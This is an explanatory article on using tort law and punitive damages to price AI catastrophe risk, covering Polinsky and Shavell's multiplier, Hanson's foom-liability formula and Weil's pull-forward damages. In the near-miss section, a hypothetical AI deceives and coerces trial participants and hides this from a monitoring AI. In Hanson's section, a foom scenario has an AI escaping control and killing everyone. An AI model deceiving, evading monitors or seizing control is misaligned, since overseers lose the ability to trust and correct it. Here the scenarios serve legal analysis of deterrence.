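# Punitive damages for the risk of AI catastrophe: the multiplier formula and whether courts could apply it

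## Damages, deterrence and harms too large to pay for

Punitive damages for the risk of AI catastrophe are a proposed legal remedy. A developer whose AI system caused a limited harm would pay for that harm and also for the much larger one the system could have caused. The economist Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil have each proposed a version since 2023. The remedy is related to an older idea in the economics of law, that a wrongdoer who may escape liability should, when caught, pay the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. Both ideas use damages to put a price on risk, so that people take care beforehand.

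### Tort suits and damages

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, and in a tort suit the injured person sues whoever committed it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, Weil gives a car accident and a punch in the face as ordinary examples.

Compensatory damages cover the loss that the plaintiff suffered. A driver who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg owes the medical bills, the lost wages and something for the pain. In theory, the payment leaves the cyclist as well off as if the crash had never happened. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or to deter. Someone who walks up to a stranger and breaks his nose may owe punitive damages as well as the hospital bill, because the blow was malicious. American law generally requires malice or recklessness before a court can award punitive damages. The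 jury normally sets the amount of both kinds of damages, while the judge decides whether the law allows punitive damages in the case.

Most tort suits are decided under negligence, where the defendant pays only if he took less care than a reasonable person would have. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian to show how narrow this inquiry is. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed so large a car. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm he caused, however careful he was. Weil's examples are a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off a hand and rubble from a dynamite blast.

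American courts reserve strict liability for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. By one widely used test, the activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect that most courts would not add AI agents to the list unless some major event pushed them to. For now, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to show negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the injury. Not building the system doesn't count as one. If a developer runs the standard safety tests and someone then tricks the model into helping with a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable.

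### How the prospect of paying changes conduct

Suppose a firm's product has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm, meaning the chance multiplied by the size, is $100,000 a year. The firm can buy precautions:

| Spent on precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
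| $30,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| $90,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $100,000 |

A firm that never has to pay for accidents will spend nothing on care, since the harm falls on other people. If it must pay for every accident, the total in the last column becomes its own cost, and it will choose to spend $30,000. That $30,000 prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Spending another $60,000 would prevent only $40,000 more, so stopping at $30,000 is best for both the firm and society. *Liability for Accidents*, a 2005 survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, states the point generally. Let x be the spending on care, a(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm. The best x for society minimizes x + a(x)h, which is also the expected cost to an injurer who always pays h.

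A negligence rule also leads the firm to take the same level of care. If courts treat spending $30,000 as reasonable care, the firm can spend that much and owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, whereas if it spent nothing it would face $100,000 of expected liability.

The two rules can lead a firm to different decisions about whether to sell a product. Say the product earns the firm $50,000 a year before these costs. Under strict liability, the firm faces a total cost of $80,000 and drops the product. Under negligence, it spends $30,000 and keeps selling, and strangers bear the other $50,000. Shavell shows that this is a general feature of negligence, because courts judge how carefully people do something but rarely whether they do too much of it. A court must measure the harm under either rule, but under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and observe what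 care the defendant took. This difference matters a good deal for AI, because nobody has a settled list of precautions that make a powerful system safe. It is one of Weil's main reasons for wanting strict liability there.

### The judgment-proof problem

The arithmetic above assumes that the injurer always pays for the whole harm. That assumption fails when a victim cannot prove who hurt him, a case the older formula handles by dividing by a probability. It also fails when everyone knows who did the harm but the injurer does not have the money.

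If a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so it behaves as if that were the size of the harm, and its own expected loss is $10 million. Suppose a safety measure that costs $50 million would remove the risk entirely. It would avoid $1 billion in expected harm, but the firm will refuse it on financial grounds because it would spend $50 million to save $10 million.

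Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Liability beyond its assets and insurance therefore does not deter it. The standard analysis, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Such a utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety. Weil similarly observes that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm grows larger.

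Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. Suppose a measure costing $8 million would halve the trillion-dollar risk. Under strict liability, the firm would refuse it, because it would save only $5 million in expected payments. Under negligence, if a court would treat the measure as due care, the firm would accept it, because it would save the full $10 million. But if the measure cost $50 million, the firm would refuse under either rule, because the cost would exceed anything it could save.

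Such a firm also will not voluntarily insure itself against the full harm. Shavell considers a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. If he bought full cover, 70 per cent of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. For the $10 billion firm facing a $1 trillion loss, the share is 99 per cent.

Leading AI developers are now worth far more than $10 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. But a developer could not pay damages equal to its market value, because that value is mostly an estimate of future profits, and a disaster traced to its product would wipe out much of it before any court had ruled. The harm could also exceed $1 trillion. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, as the host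 of the AXRP interview pointed out. At that rate, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, although Weil noted that tort awards for a death tend to be lower.

Human extinction is the extreme case. A bankrupt firm still hands over its assets, and a richer firm hands over more. After extinction there would be no plaintiff, no court and nobody to pay, so the expected payment is zero however much capital or insurance the firm has. The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. Weil answers that a person's own death weighs less in a decision than the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of every later generation would if that person had to bear them all.

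### Uninsurable harm and the limits of insurance

Uninsurable harm here means harm so large that no developer or insurer could pay for it, or that no court would be left to order payment. This includes extinction, a collapse that stops the legal system from working, and a disaster that leaves the courts open but costs more than anyone could pay. Most of the expected harm from AI is uninsurable, according to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law review article that sets out his proposal. The claim depends on how likely one thinks such catastrophes are, and many people think they are very unlikely. If the claim is right, a legal system that compensated every victim it could would still not make developers pay for most of the risk they create.

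Estimates of when a harm becomes too large to pay for differ widely. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that insurance policies "tend to top out around $10 billion", which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure for the value of a life. His earlier article used a threshold of $1 trillion. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the article, Weil estimated that suing several companies jointly would raise the limit by less than a factor of ten.

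The cover that AI developers have actually bought seems to be much smaller than either figure. The largest reported amount is OpenAI's. *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that people familiar with the policy put its cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, while another person said the figure was significantly lower. Even $300 million is 3 per cent of Weil's ceiling. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said that the sector did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. He said insurers cannot afford a mistake by a provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Car insurance works because drivers mostly crash independently, but a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use could bring in all their claims at once.

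More recent evidence supports this. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and even of the whole industry (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also disclosed that its present policies might not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show how much insurers could cover. More concretely, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), a tiny sum compared with the damage from the catastrophes in question.

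If the threshold were set too high, neither compensation nor punitive damages would cover some harms. Suppose the law treated everything under $1 trillion as insurable, but a developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion. After a $200 billion disaster, $190 billion would go unpaid, and no earlier punitive award would have made the developer pay for that risk. Weil would therefore start with a low threshold and let developers argue for a higher one. A developer that could show it had a $100 billion insurance policy would have its threshold raised to $100 billion.

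### Near misses

A near miss is an incident that did limited, payable harm but could have done uninsurable harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the fullest version of Weil's main example, a clinical trial. An AI system running a trial of a risky new drug has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of telling its human overseers, it deceives some people into taking part, coerces others, and hides what it has done, even from a second AI system that the company trusts to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

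The system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued its task in ways its users and makers did not intend. This happened to come to light in a setting where the damage was limited, perhaps because the system's goals were narrow, it planned only a short way ahead, or it understood little about its own situation. A more capable system with the same disposition might have behaved well until it had an opportunity to do something far worse. Weil argues that the people who deployed the system could not have known in advance that it would fail in the milder way. They presumably thought it would not fail like this at all.

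In Weil's example, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages. Such awards, called pull-forward damages, charge the developer in a near-miss case for the uninsurable harm it risked. The total is about 200 times the compensation, but a firm worth $10 billion could pay it, and a firm that expected such a bill would have had a reason to delay the deployment or make it safer. Weil stipulates the 0.2 per cent figure, and his account of the trial includes nothing from which a real jury could derive it.

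### Where the disagreement lies

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell hold that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer is held liable for it, so that injurers who sometimes escape liability still pay for the full harm on average. When a smaller incident comes to court, Hanson and Weil would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked. Weil was still arguing for this, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance, in a talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Defenders of the traditional view answer that punitive damages are for blameworthy conduct, not for activity that was merely risky. Others would put a price on catastrophic risk before any incident happens, through insurance requirements or fees.

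Part of this dispute is about the purpose of punishment, which no measurement will settle. Much of the rest is factual. Do small AI incidents and catastrophes have the same causes, so that a developer's work to prevent the former also makes the latter less likely? Could a court defensibly estimate a system's expected catastrophic harm when experts disagree about it so widely? Could it estimate the chance that a dangerous system will ever produce an incident that someone detects, traces to the developer and successfully sues over? Would jurors use a formula if a judge gave them one?

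## The case for dividing harm by the probability of being held liable

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that to deter harm properly, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The size of the award should also depend on that chance. Jeremy Bentham had stated the underlying idea by the start of the nineteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form in his 1968 work on crime.

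### Deriving the formula

Let h be the harm, p the probability that a court holds the injurer liable for it, and D the total damages he then pays. When he decides how careful to be, he expects an accident to cost him pD. One who pays only some of the time will take as much care as one who always pays h if his expected payment is also h:

pD = h, so D = h/p

Compensation accounts for h of this. The punitive part is the remainder, h/p − h, which equals h(1 − p)/p.

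Suppose a factory will poison a neighbour's well, doing $100,000 of harm, unless it buys a filter for $60,000. The neighbour has a one-in-four chance of tracing the pollution to the factory and winning in court. If courts award only compensation, the factory expects to pay $25,000 and will not buy the filter, even though the filter costs less than the harm it prevents. Under the formula, damages are $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. The factory now expects to pay $100,000, so it buys the filter.

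The same award would be a mistake if the neighbour were certain to win. The factory would buy a $300,000 filter to avoid paying $400,000 in damages, even though the filter would prevent only $100,000 of harm, and society would be $200,000 worse off. Shavell (2002) argues in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that damages above the harm lead to too much care and, at least under strict liability, too little of the activity. He therefore treats the multiplier only as a correction for the chance that injurers escape liability. He also notes that "punitive" is just the conventional name for damages that exceed losses, and that some reasons for awarding them have little to do with punishment.

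Shavell mentions several ways injurers escape liability: a driver flees the scene, a firm releases an untraceable pollutant into the air, or victims do not sue because it costs too much. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, breaks the probability into three steps: someone must detect the harm, someone must sue, and the court must find the defendant liable. If people detect four leaks in five, half of the victims of detected leaks sue, and five suits in eight succeed, p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625, or 25 per cent.

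The p in the formula is the probability of being held liable that the injurer faced when he chose his precautions. By the time a court sets damages, the victim has already found him and proved the case, so a court using hindsight would always set p at one, and no defendant would ever pay multiplied damages. Under Craswell's rule, a court should estimate p from what the defendant knew when he chose his precautions. The court may add later facts only if they were as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. But the injurer's conduct depends on his own belief about p, so a firm that overestimates its chance of escaping liability will take too little care even if the court's estimate is right.

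Craswell writes that Polinsky and Shavell think rough estimates will often do. Firms respond to the average award they expect, so errors in individual cases need not matter if they are unbiased. But the awards must be right on average, and unbiased guesses about p, the probability of being held liable, do not guarantee this. Suppose the true p is 25 per cent, and half of all juries guess 10 per cent while the other half guess 40 per cent. The guesses average 25 per cent, but the multipliers are 10 and 2.5, which average 6.25 instead of 4. The distortion gets worse as p gets smaller, because a small error in a small p changes 1/p a lot.

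### Wealth, malice and punishment

The formula uses only h and p. American courts also consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how rich he is, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that both practices conflict with deterrence. In the factory example, an owner worth $1 million and an owner worth $10 billion both compare a $60,000 filter with an expected payment of $100,000. Increasing the award against the richer owner would only lead him to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Wealth does affect deterrence when the defendant has too little money to pay the award.

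The formula does not require malice. A well-meaning firm whose pollution is hard to trace may owe several times the harm it causes, while a reckless driver who crashes into a police station owes only compensation, because he was almost certain to be held liable. Someone who conceals his conduct will usually pay more under the formula, but only because concealment lowers the probability of being held liable.

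Polinsky and Shavell allow one exception, for people who gain from the harm itself. Shavell contrasts a man who breaks his neighbour's windows because he enjoys the neighbour's distress with someone who breaks a window by accident while playing catch. Society may not want to count the first man's enjoyment as a benefit. If breaking a $1,000 window is worth $5,000 to him, compensation will not stop him even if he is certain to pay it, so damages must exceed $5,000. Malice matters here because it is evidence of a gain that society does not want anyone to have.

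They treat punishment as a separate goal, and find that punitive damages serve it well against individuals but badly against corporations. An individual who pays them is punished directly. When a corporation pays, the cost often falls on its shareholders and customers, and the employees to blame may suffer no more than they otherwise would have. On this view, a court could find a company's conduct outrageous, make the company pay, and still not punish anyone responsible.

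Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages*, notes that punitive damages are not supposed to be awarded for accidents or ordinary negligence. The formula could call for them in either case.

In *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010), the law professor Steve Calandrillo argued that courts should drop the requirement of egregious conduct. He gives two main reasons. Courts cannot consistently turn society's disapproval into a dollar figure, so awards that depend on it are bound to be arbitrary. Such awards also do harm when the defendant had no chance of escaping liability, because they raise prices too far and lead people to buy too little of a useful product. He would have jurors ignore the defendant's wealth and ask what sum would lead someone in that position to take the right amount of care.

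The formula does not depend on the defendant's record, although he sometimes describes punitive damages as making up for earlier occasions when the defendant avoided paying. A factory that has polluted only one well, and been sued for it, still owes $400,000 if it had a three-in-four chance of escaping liability when it decided against the filter.

Calandrillo also attacks the Supreme Court's presumption that punitive damages should not exceed ten times actual damages. Under the formula, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is (1 − p)/p, which exceeds ten when p is below one in eleven. A ceiling of ten would therefore cut awards in the cases where injurers escape liability most often.

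Calandrillo's main case is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it shows how much depends on how h is measured. A tanker's owner could hardly expect a spill of that size to go unnoticed, so the formula seems to leave little room for punitive damages. Yet Calandrillo contributed to a brief supporting them. He argues that maritime law left much of the harm out of the compensatory award, including large economic losses to fishermen and local tourism, emotional and cultural harm, and damage still unknown at the time of the trial. Punitive damages would have made up some of the difference. Craswell reports that Polinsky and Shavell would not use punitive damages this way. They think such losses often cost too much to measure, and that where measurement is affordable, legislatures or courts should change the compensation rules to include them.

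### One multiplier for each case, one for everybody, or a fixed fine

The factory faced the same p whether or not it was careful, but in practice careful injurers are often more likely to escape liability. A firm that took more precautions is more likely to persuade a court that it was not negligent, and if its accidents are smaller, fewer victims will find it worthwhile to sue. Craswell shows that the right award then depends on how the law sets penalties. Courts might calculate a multiplier for each defendant, apply one multiplier to everybody, or charge everybody the same fine. Few legal systems, if any, do the first. American antitrust law triples damages for all plaintiffs, and traffic fines are often the same whatever harm the driver did.

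His example is a firm with a 1 per cent chance of a toxic leak. The leak would cause $6 million of harm, or $5 million if the firm changed its operations. The change lowers expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

If p is 25 per cent with or without the alteration, compensatory damages give the firm too little reason to make it. The firm's expected payment falls from $15,000 to $12,500, a saving of $2,500, and a multiplier of four raises the saving to the correct $10,000. But if the alteration also lowers p to 10 per cent, the expected payment under compensation alone falls from $15,000 to $5,000. The saving is then $10,000, which is correct without a multiplier. The firm still pays only a fraction of the harm it does, but its decision about the alteration depends on how much the alteration reduces its expected payment.

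A multiplier calculated for each defendant still works here. The firm that made no alteration gets a multiplier of four and pays $24 million if a court holds it liable. The firm that made the alteration gets a multiplier of ten and pays $50 million. Their expected payments are $60,000 and $50,000, so the saving is again $10,000. The method works however p changes with care, because dividing the award by p cancels the p in the expected payment. But the more careful firm pays about twice as much for a smaller leak, which Craswell concedes may offend people's sense of justice.

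If a legislature sets a single multiplier from the average p, and a third of firms make the alteration, the average is 20 per cent and the multiplier is five. A firm then expects to pay $75,000 without the alteration and $25,000 with it, so it would spend up to $50,000 on something worth $10,000. Lowering the multiplier to four, which is no higher than 1/p for any firm, does not solve the problem because the saving is still $40,000. The single multiplier magnifies the reward that careful firms already get from their lower p.

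Under a fixed fine, doing less harm no longer reduces the amount a firm pays if it is held liable, so its only reward for improving is a lower chance of paying. The table applies Craswell's method with p at 25 per cent before the alteration and at several values after it. Craswell calculated some of the figures, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic.

| p after the alteration | h/p without the alteration | h/p with the alteration | Best single multiplier | Best fixed fine |
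|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $24 million | $20 million | 4 | None works |
| 24% | $24 million | $20.8 million | 3.3 | $100 million |
| 20% | $24 million | $25 million | 2 | $20 million |
| 10% | $24 million | $50 million | 1 | $6.7 million |
| 5% | $24 million | $100 million | 0.8 | $5 million |

In the bottom row, the best single multiplier is below one, so even compensatory damages would cause too much care. The best fine is far above h/p when the alteration hardly changes p, and far below h/p when it changes p a lot.

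The general formulas use calculus. Let h(x) be the harm a leak does and p(x) the chance of having to pay for it when the firm spends x on precautions. Let h′ and p′ be the rates at which they change as x rises. If the chance of a leak is fixed, the best single multiplier is

h′/(h′p + hp′)

and the best fixed fine is h′/p′, with everything measured at the best level of precaution. When p does not depend on care, p′ is zero and the multiplier reduces to 1/p. When care lowers p, the term hp′ makes the denominator larger in size, and the multiplier falls below 1/p. Craswell concludes that a single multiplier should never be higher than the conventional formula implies and should usually be lower, while a fixed fine could be higher or lower.

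Craswell thinks better conduct usually lowers p, the probability of being held liable, but there are exceptions. For example, whether the police catch a speeding driver depends mostly on whether an officer happens to be there. Under strict liability, care may not affect the verdict, though it can still affect whether anyone detects the harm or sues over it.

The individually calculated multiplier also has an advantage under strict liability, which makes firms consider whether to carry on the activity at all. If courts award only compensation, the firm whose p falls to 10 per cent has the right incentive to make the alteration. Afterwards, though, it expects to pay only $5,000 for an activity with an expected harm of $50,000, so it will keep going even if the activity earns it just $20,000. Dividing the harm by p would make it stop. Under negligence, this advantage mostly disappears.

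The conventional multiplier is also simpler to calculate. A court applying h/p needs to know how much harm the defendant did and how likely he was to be held liable. To find the best single multiplier, someone must also work out how both figures would have changed if he had behaved slightly better or worse. A legislature or agency could do this once for a whole class of cases and commission statistical studies to help, but it would have to decide in advance which cases belong together. Craswell judges that the conventional multiplier may be the best remedy in "a fairly small set of cases", and finds its advantages and drawbacks harder to weigh in other cases.

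Large multipliers have another drawback when people dislike risk. To a defendant who is risk-averse and cannot insure, a 25 per cent chance of paying $20 million is more than four times as bad as the same chance of paying $5 million, so the formula deters him too much. Craswell adds that customers may suffer even if the defendant is insured. If a product's defects do $5 million of harm and its maker pays a quarter of the time, the price must cover $1.25 million of expected damages. With a multiplier of four, it must cover $5 million. Every buyer pays more, and the few who win lawsuits collect four times their losses. Most buyers would prefer the lower price to a small chance of a large award. This argument does not apply to strangers, who buy nothing from the firm.

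### When lawsuits are expensive

The basic formula also assumes that the size of the award does not affect p. If victims don't sue because suing is expensive, a larger award will lead more of them to sue. A victim who has lost v and must spend c on a lawsuit will sue if mv is at least c, where m is the multiplier. Someone who has lost $2,000 will not spend $5,000 to recover it, but will sue if a multiplier of four makes the claim worth $8,000. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli 2002) gives the extreme case. If one victim in ten sues and courts therefore multiply damages by ten, every victim may sue, and injurers will then pay ten times the harm. The court has to set the multiplier according to how many victims will sue once it applies.

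Lawsuits also use up resources, so the law has two possible goals. It could make injurers bear the full cost of their conduct, including what their victims spend on litigation. Or it could minimize the combined cost of injuries, precautions and lawsuits. Hylton and Miceli show that these goals can call for very different awards.

In one example, an injury costs the victim $100. The injurer can spend $20 on care, which cuts the chance of an injury from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. A lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims sue, the injurer takes care, and society's expected cost is $20 plus a quarter of the $222 in harm and legal costs, or $75.50. If they cannot sue, he takes no care, and the expected cost is three-quarters of $100, or $75, which is 50 cents less. Any multiplier below 0.61 minimizes total costs, because victims would then recover less than the $61 they would spend to sue, so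 none would.

To make the injurer bear all the costs, the award would instead have to rise. Each injury that leads to a suit costs society $222. With a $100 award, the injurer pays $161 of this, including his own legal bill. Hylton and Miceli divide $222 by $161 to get a multiplier of 1.38. But a larger award does not increase his legal bill, so the award itself would have to cover the remaining $61. It would rise to $161, a multiplier of 1.61 on damages alone.

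The case against lawsuits in this example depends on legal costs being very high relative to the harm. If the injury cost $1,000 and everything else stayed the same, society's expected cost would be $300.50 with lawsuits and $750 without them. As legal costs rise relative to harm, the multiplier that minimizes total costs falls towards zero, while the one that makes injurers pay for everything keeps rising. Similarly, in an earlier model by Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld, the best award could be above or below compensation, depending on how much care reduces harm. This objection to multiplying damages is therefore strongest for small claims and weak where a lawsuit costs a tiny fraction of the harm.

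Hylton and Miceli also used data from two studies of American litigation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to estimate the multiplier that would make injurers bear the full cost of the harm they cause. They estimated roughly two for the tort system as a whole and for car accidents, and found no strong case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They describe these estimates as preliminary, but the figures are much smaller than the multipliers of 10 or 20 that result when p is 10 or 5 per cent. They also concern harms common enough for researchers to have counted the lawsuits.

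### Where the formula stops working

Multiplying damages makes the judgment-proof problem worse. A firm with $10 billion can pay for a $4 billion disaster. But if p is one in four, the formula sets damages at $16 billion, and the firm can pay only $10 billion. Its expected payment is therefore $2.5 billion, less than the $4 billion harm. The formula gives full deterrence only if h/p is no more than the injurer can pay. With a p of one in four, this firm faces the right incentives only for harms of up to $2.5 billion. Craswell notes that the threat of larger penalties could even weaken deterrence by encouraging firms to operate with less capital.

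The formula therefore fails for some harms that the developer could afford to compensate. If the developer can't afford to compensate the harm in the first place, multiplying the award achieves nothing, because the developer loses everything it has either way.

For human extinction, the probability of being held liable, p, is zero. The formula h/p is then undefined, and no other award would work either, because the developer's expected payment, pD, is zero for every value of D. A court that wanted to make a developer pay for this risk would have to do so in a case about a different harm, before any extinction occurred and while the developer still had money.

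## The case for charging expected catastrophe to smaller AI incidents

Hanson and Weil keep the aim of the multiplier, which is that a firm deciding how careful to be should expect to pay as much as the harm it expects to cause, but they change the event that triggers payment. Polinsky and Shavell raise damages in the cases that reach court to make up for similar cases that don't. This cannot work for extinction, because no extinction case ever reaches court. But a decision that creates a small risk of extinction may also create a larger risk of a lesser accident, after which an injured person can sue, a court can hear the case and the developer still has money. Pull-forward damages add the expected cost of the catastrophe to the damages for that accident.

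A firm worth $10 billion that runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm would refuse a $50 million safety measure that removes the risk, because the measure would save it only $10 million in expected liability. If its product were certain to cause a minor accident first, and a court would then charge it $1 billion for the expected harm from the catastrophe, the firm would buy the measure to avoid the charge. It would still do so if the minor accident had a one-in-two chance of happening, since the expected charge would be $500 million. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the expected charge would be only $10 million, and the firm would refuse again unless the court raised the charge to make up for the low chance. Without such an increase, the scheme works only if minor accidents are fairly likely.

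The prospect of paying these damages changes the firm's conduct. Weil told the AXRP podcast that if the rule were in place beforehand, developers might take so much care that no court ever had to apply it. When the host asked whether criminal law does anything similar, Weil mentioned attempted murder. Someone who tries to kill and fails gets a longer sentence than someone who beats a victim with no sign of wanting to kill. The comparison is loose, because the would-be murderer intended the greater harm and an AI developer normally would not.

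### Hanson's rule

Hanson's 2023 blog post *Foom Liability* deals with one route to catastrophe, "foom", which is slang for a sudden, enormous increase in an AI system's abilities. In this scenario, a system assigned to improve itself finds an innovation that quickly makes it far better at a wide range of tasks. It becomes an agent, and its values change greatly. Its owners fail to notice or to act until it can hide its plans or escape their control, and it then kills everyone.

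Hanson is less worried about this than some people are. He reasons that because the story needs so many things to go wrong, there should be many incomplete versions for every complete one. In one of these, a system tries to hide its plans and fails. If developers must pay more the closer an incident comes to the full story, their efforts to avoid near misses should also make the full story less likely. He would make the liability strict, because nobody can yet judge the proper level of care, and would require developers to carry insurance. The damages are

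D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer owes and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a sum of money greater than zero and F is a number greater than one. Hanson leaves both open for policymakers to choose. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
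- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

This N is a count from zero to eight, unlike the N in Weil's formula, which is the uninsurable harm expected from a system, measured in money.

In Weil's clinical trial example, an AI system deceived and coerced people into testing a dangerous drug, and H is $10 million. Suppose M is also $10 million and F is 4. The system was an agent and it deceived people on purpose, so the count is at least two, and damages are $20 million × 4², or $320 million. A jury might also find that the company monitored the system negligently, because it relied on a second AI system that the first one fooled. That would raise damages to $1.28 billion. If the system's wide scope of tasks also contributed, damages would reach $5.12 billion. The table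 gives the results for other values of F.

| Conditions counted | F = 2 | F = 4 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80 million | $320 million | $2 billion |
| 3 | $160 million | $1.28 billion | $20 billion |
| 4 | $320 million | $5.12 billion | $200 billion |
| 8 | $5.12 billion | $1.31 trillion | $2,000 trillion |

Hanson does not derive the exponent, but one interpretation would explain it. Suppose the catastrophe needs all eight conditions, and each condition missing from an incident had an independent 1/F chance of being present. An incident with six conditions then had a 1/F² chance of becoming the catastrophe, and one with seven had a 1/F chance, so each further condition multiplies the expected harm by F. On this interpretation, though, damages should not rise in proportion to H, because the catastrophe would have been equally large whether the incident hurt ten people or a thousand.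 A large M makes damages depend less on H, since H is then a smaller share of the sum. It also means that an incident that did almost no harm could still lead to a large award.

### Weil's formula

Weil set out his own calculation in 2024, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive award.
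- N is the total uninsurable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct, judged when the defendant trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total payable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct. Weil also describes it as the payable harm the system has actually done, which can be a very different figure.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning the percentage fall in that risk for each one per cent fall in the injury when the developer takes precautions against the injury.
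- EA is the average elasticity over all the payable harms.

The first fraction divides the punitive damages according to how badly each plaintiff was hurt. The second shifts them towards injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. If precautions that halve an injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. When every plaintiff suffered the same kind of harm, EP equals EA and the second fraction equals 1. That is why each of the hundred patients in the clinical trial received one hundredth of the $2 billion.

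N covers every outcome too large to pay for. In one of Weil's examples on AXRP, a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to N. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the second risk adds $80 billion. These figures exclude future generations. Existing tort law might count even less, because in almost every state nobody can sue for the value that a dead person's life had to that person. Taken literally, that rule would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far.

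Suppose we count only the extinction risk, so N is $80 billion, and the system has harmed two groups of people. The first group lost $100 million because the system deceived them and hid this from its developer. Training that made the system less deceptive would reduce the risk of catastrophe in the same proportion, so this group's elasticity is 1. The second group lost $300 million through the system's ordinary errors. Work to prevent those errors would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less, and this group's elasticity is 0.2.

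The first group suffered a quarter of the total harm and the second three-quarters. Weighting each group's elasticity by its share of the harm gives an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The unweighted average is 0.6.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm suffered | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.2 | |
| Punitive damages if EA is 0.4 | $50 billion | $30 billion | $80 billion |
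| Punitive damages if EA is 0.6 | $33 billion | $20 billion | $53 billion |

With the harm-weighted average, the awards add up to N, so the developer pays for the whole risk. The developer pays for only two-thirds of it under the simple average. The simple average can also overcharge. If the first group had suffered the $300 million and the second the $100 million, the awards would have totaled $107 billion.

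Another problem with the simple average is that it depends on how the court groups the plaintiffs. Splitting the second group into three groups of $100 million each would lower the average to 0.4 and raise the total to $80 billion, without changing anyone's injury. Weil says only that EA is an average. It has to be the harm-weighted average to achieve his goal of making developers expect to pay for roughly the harm they expect to cause.

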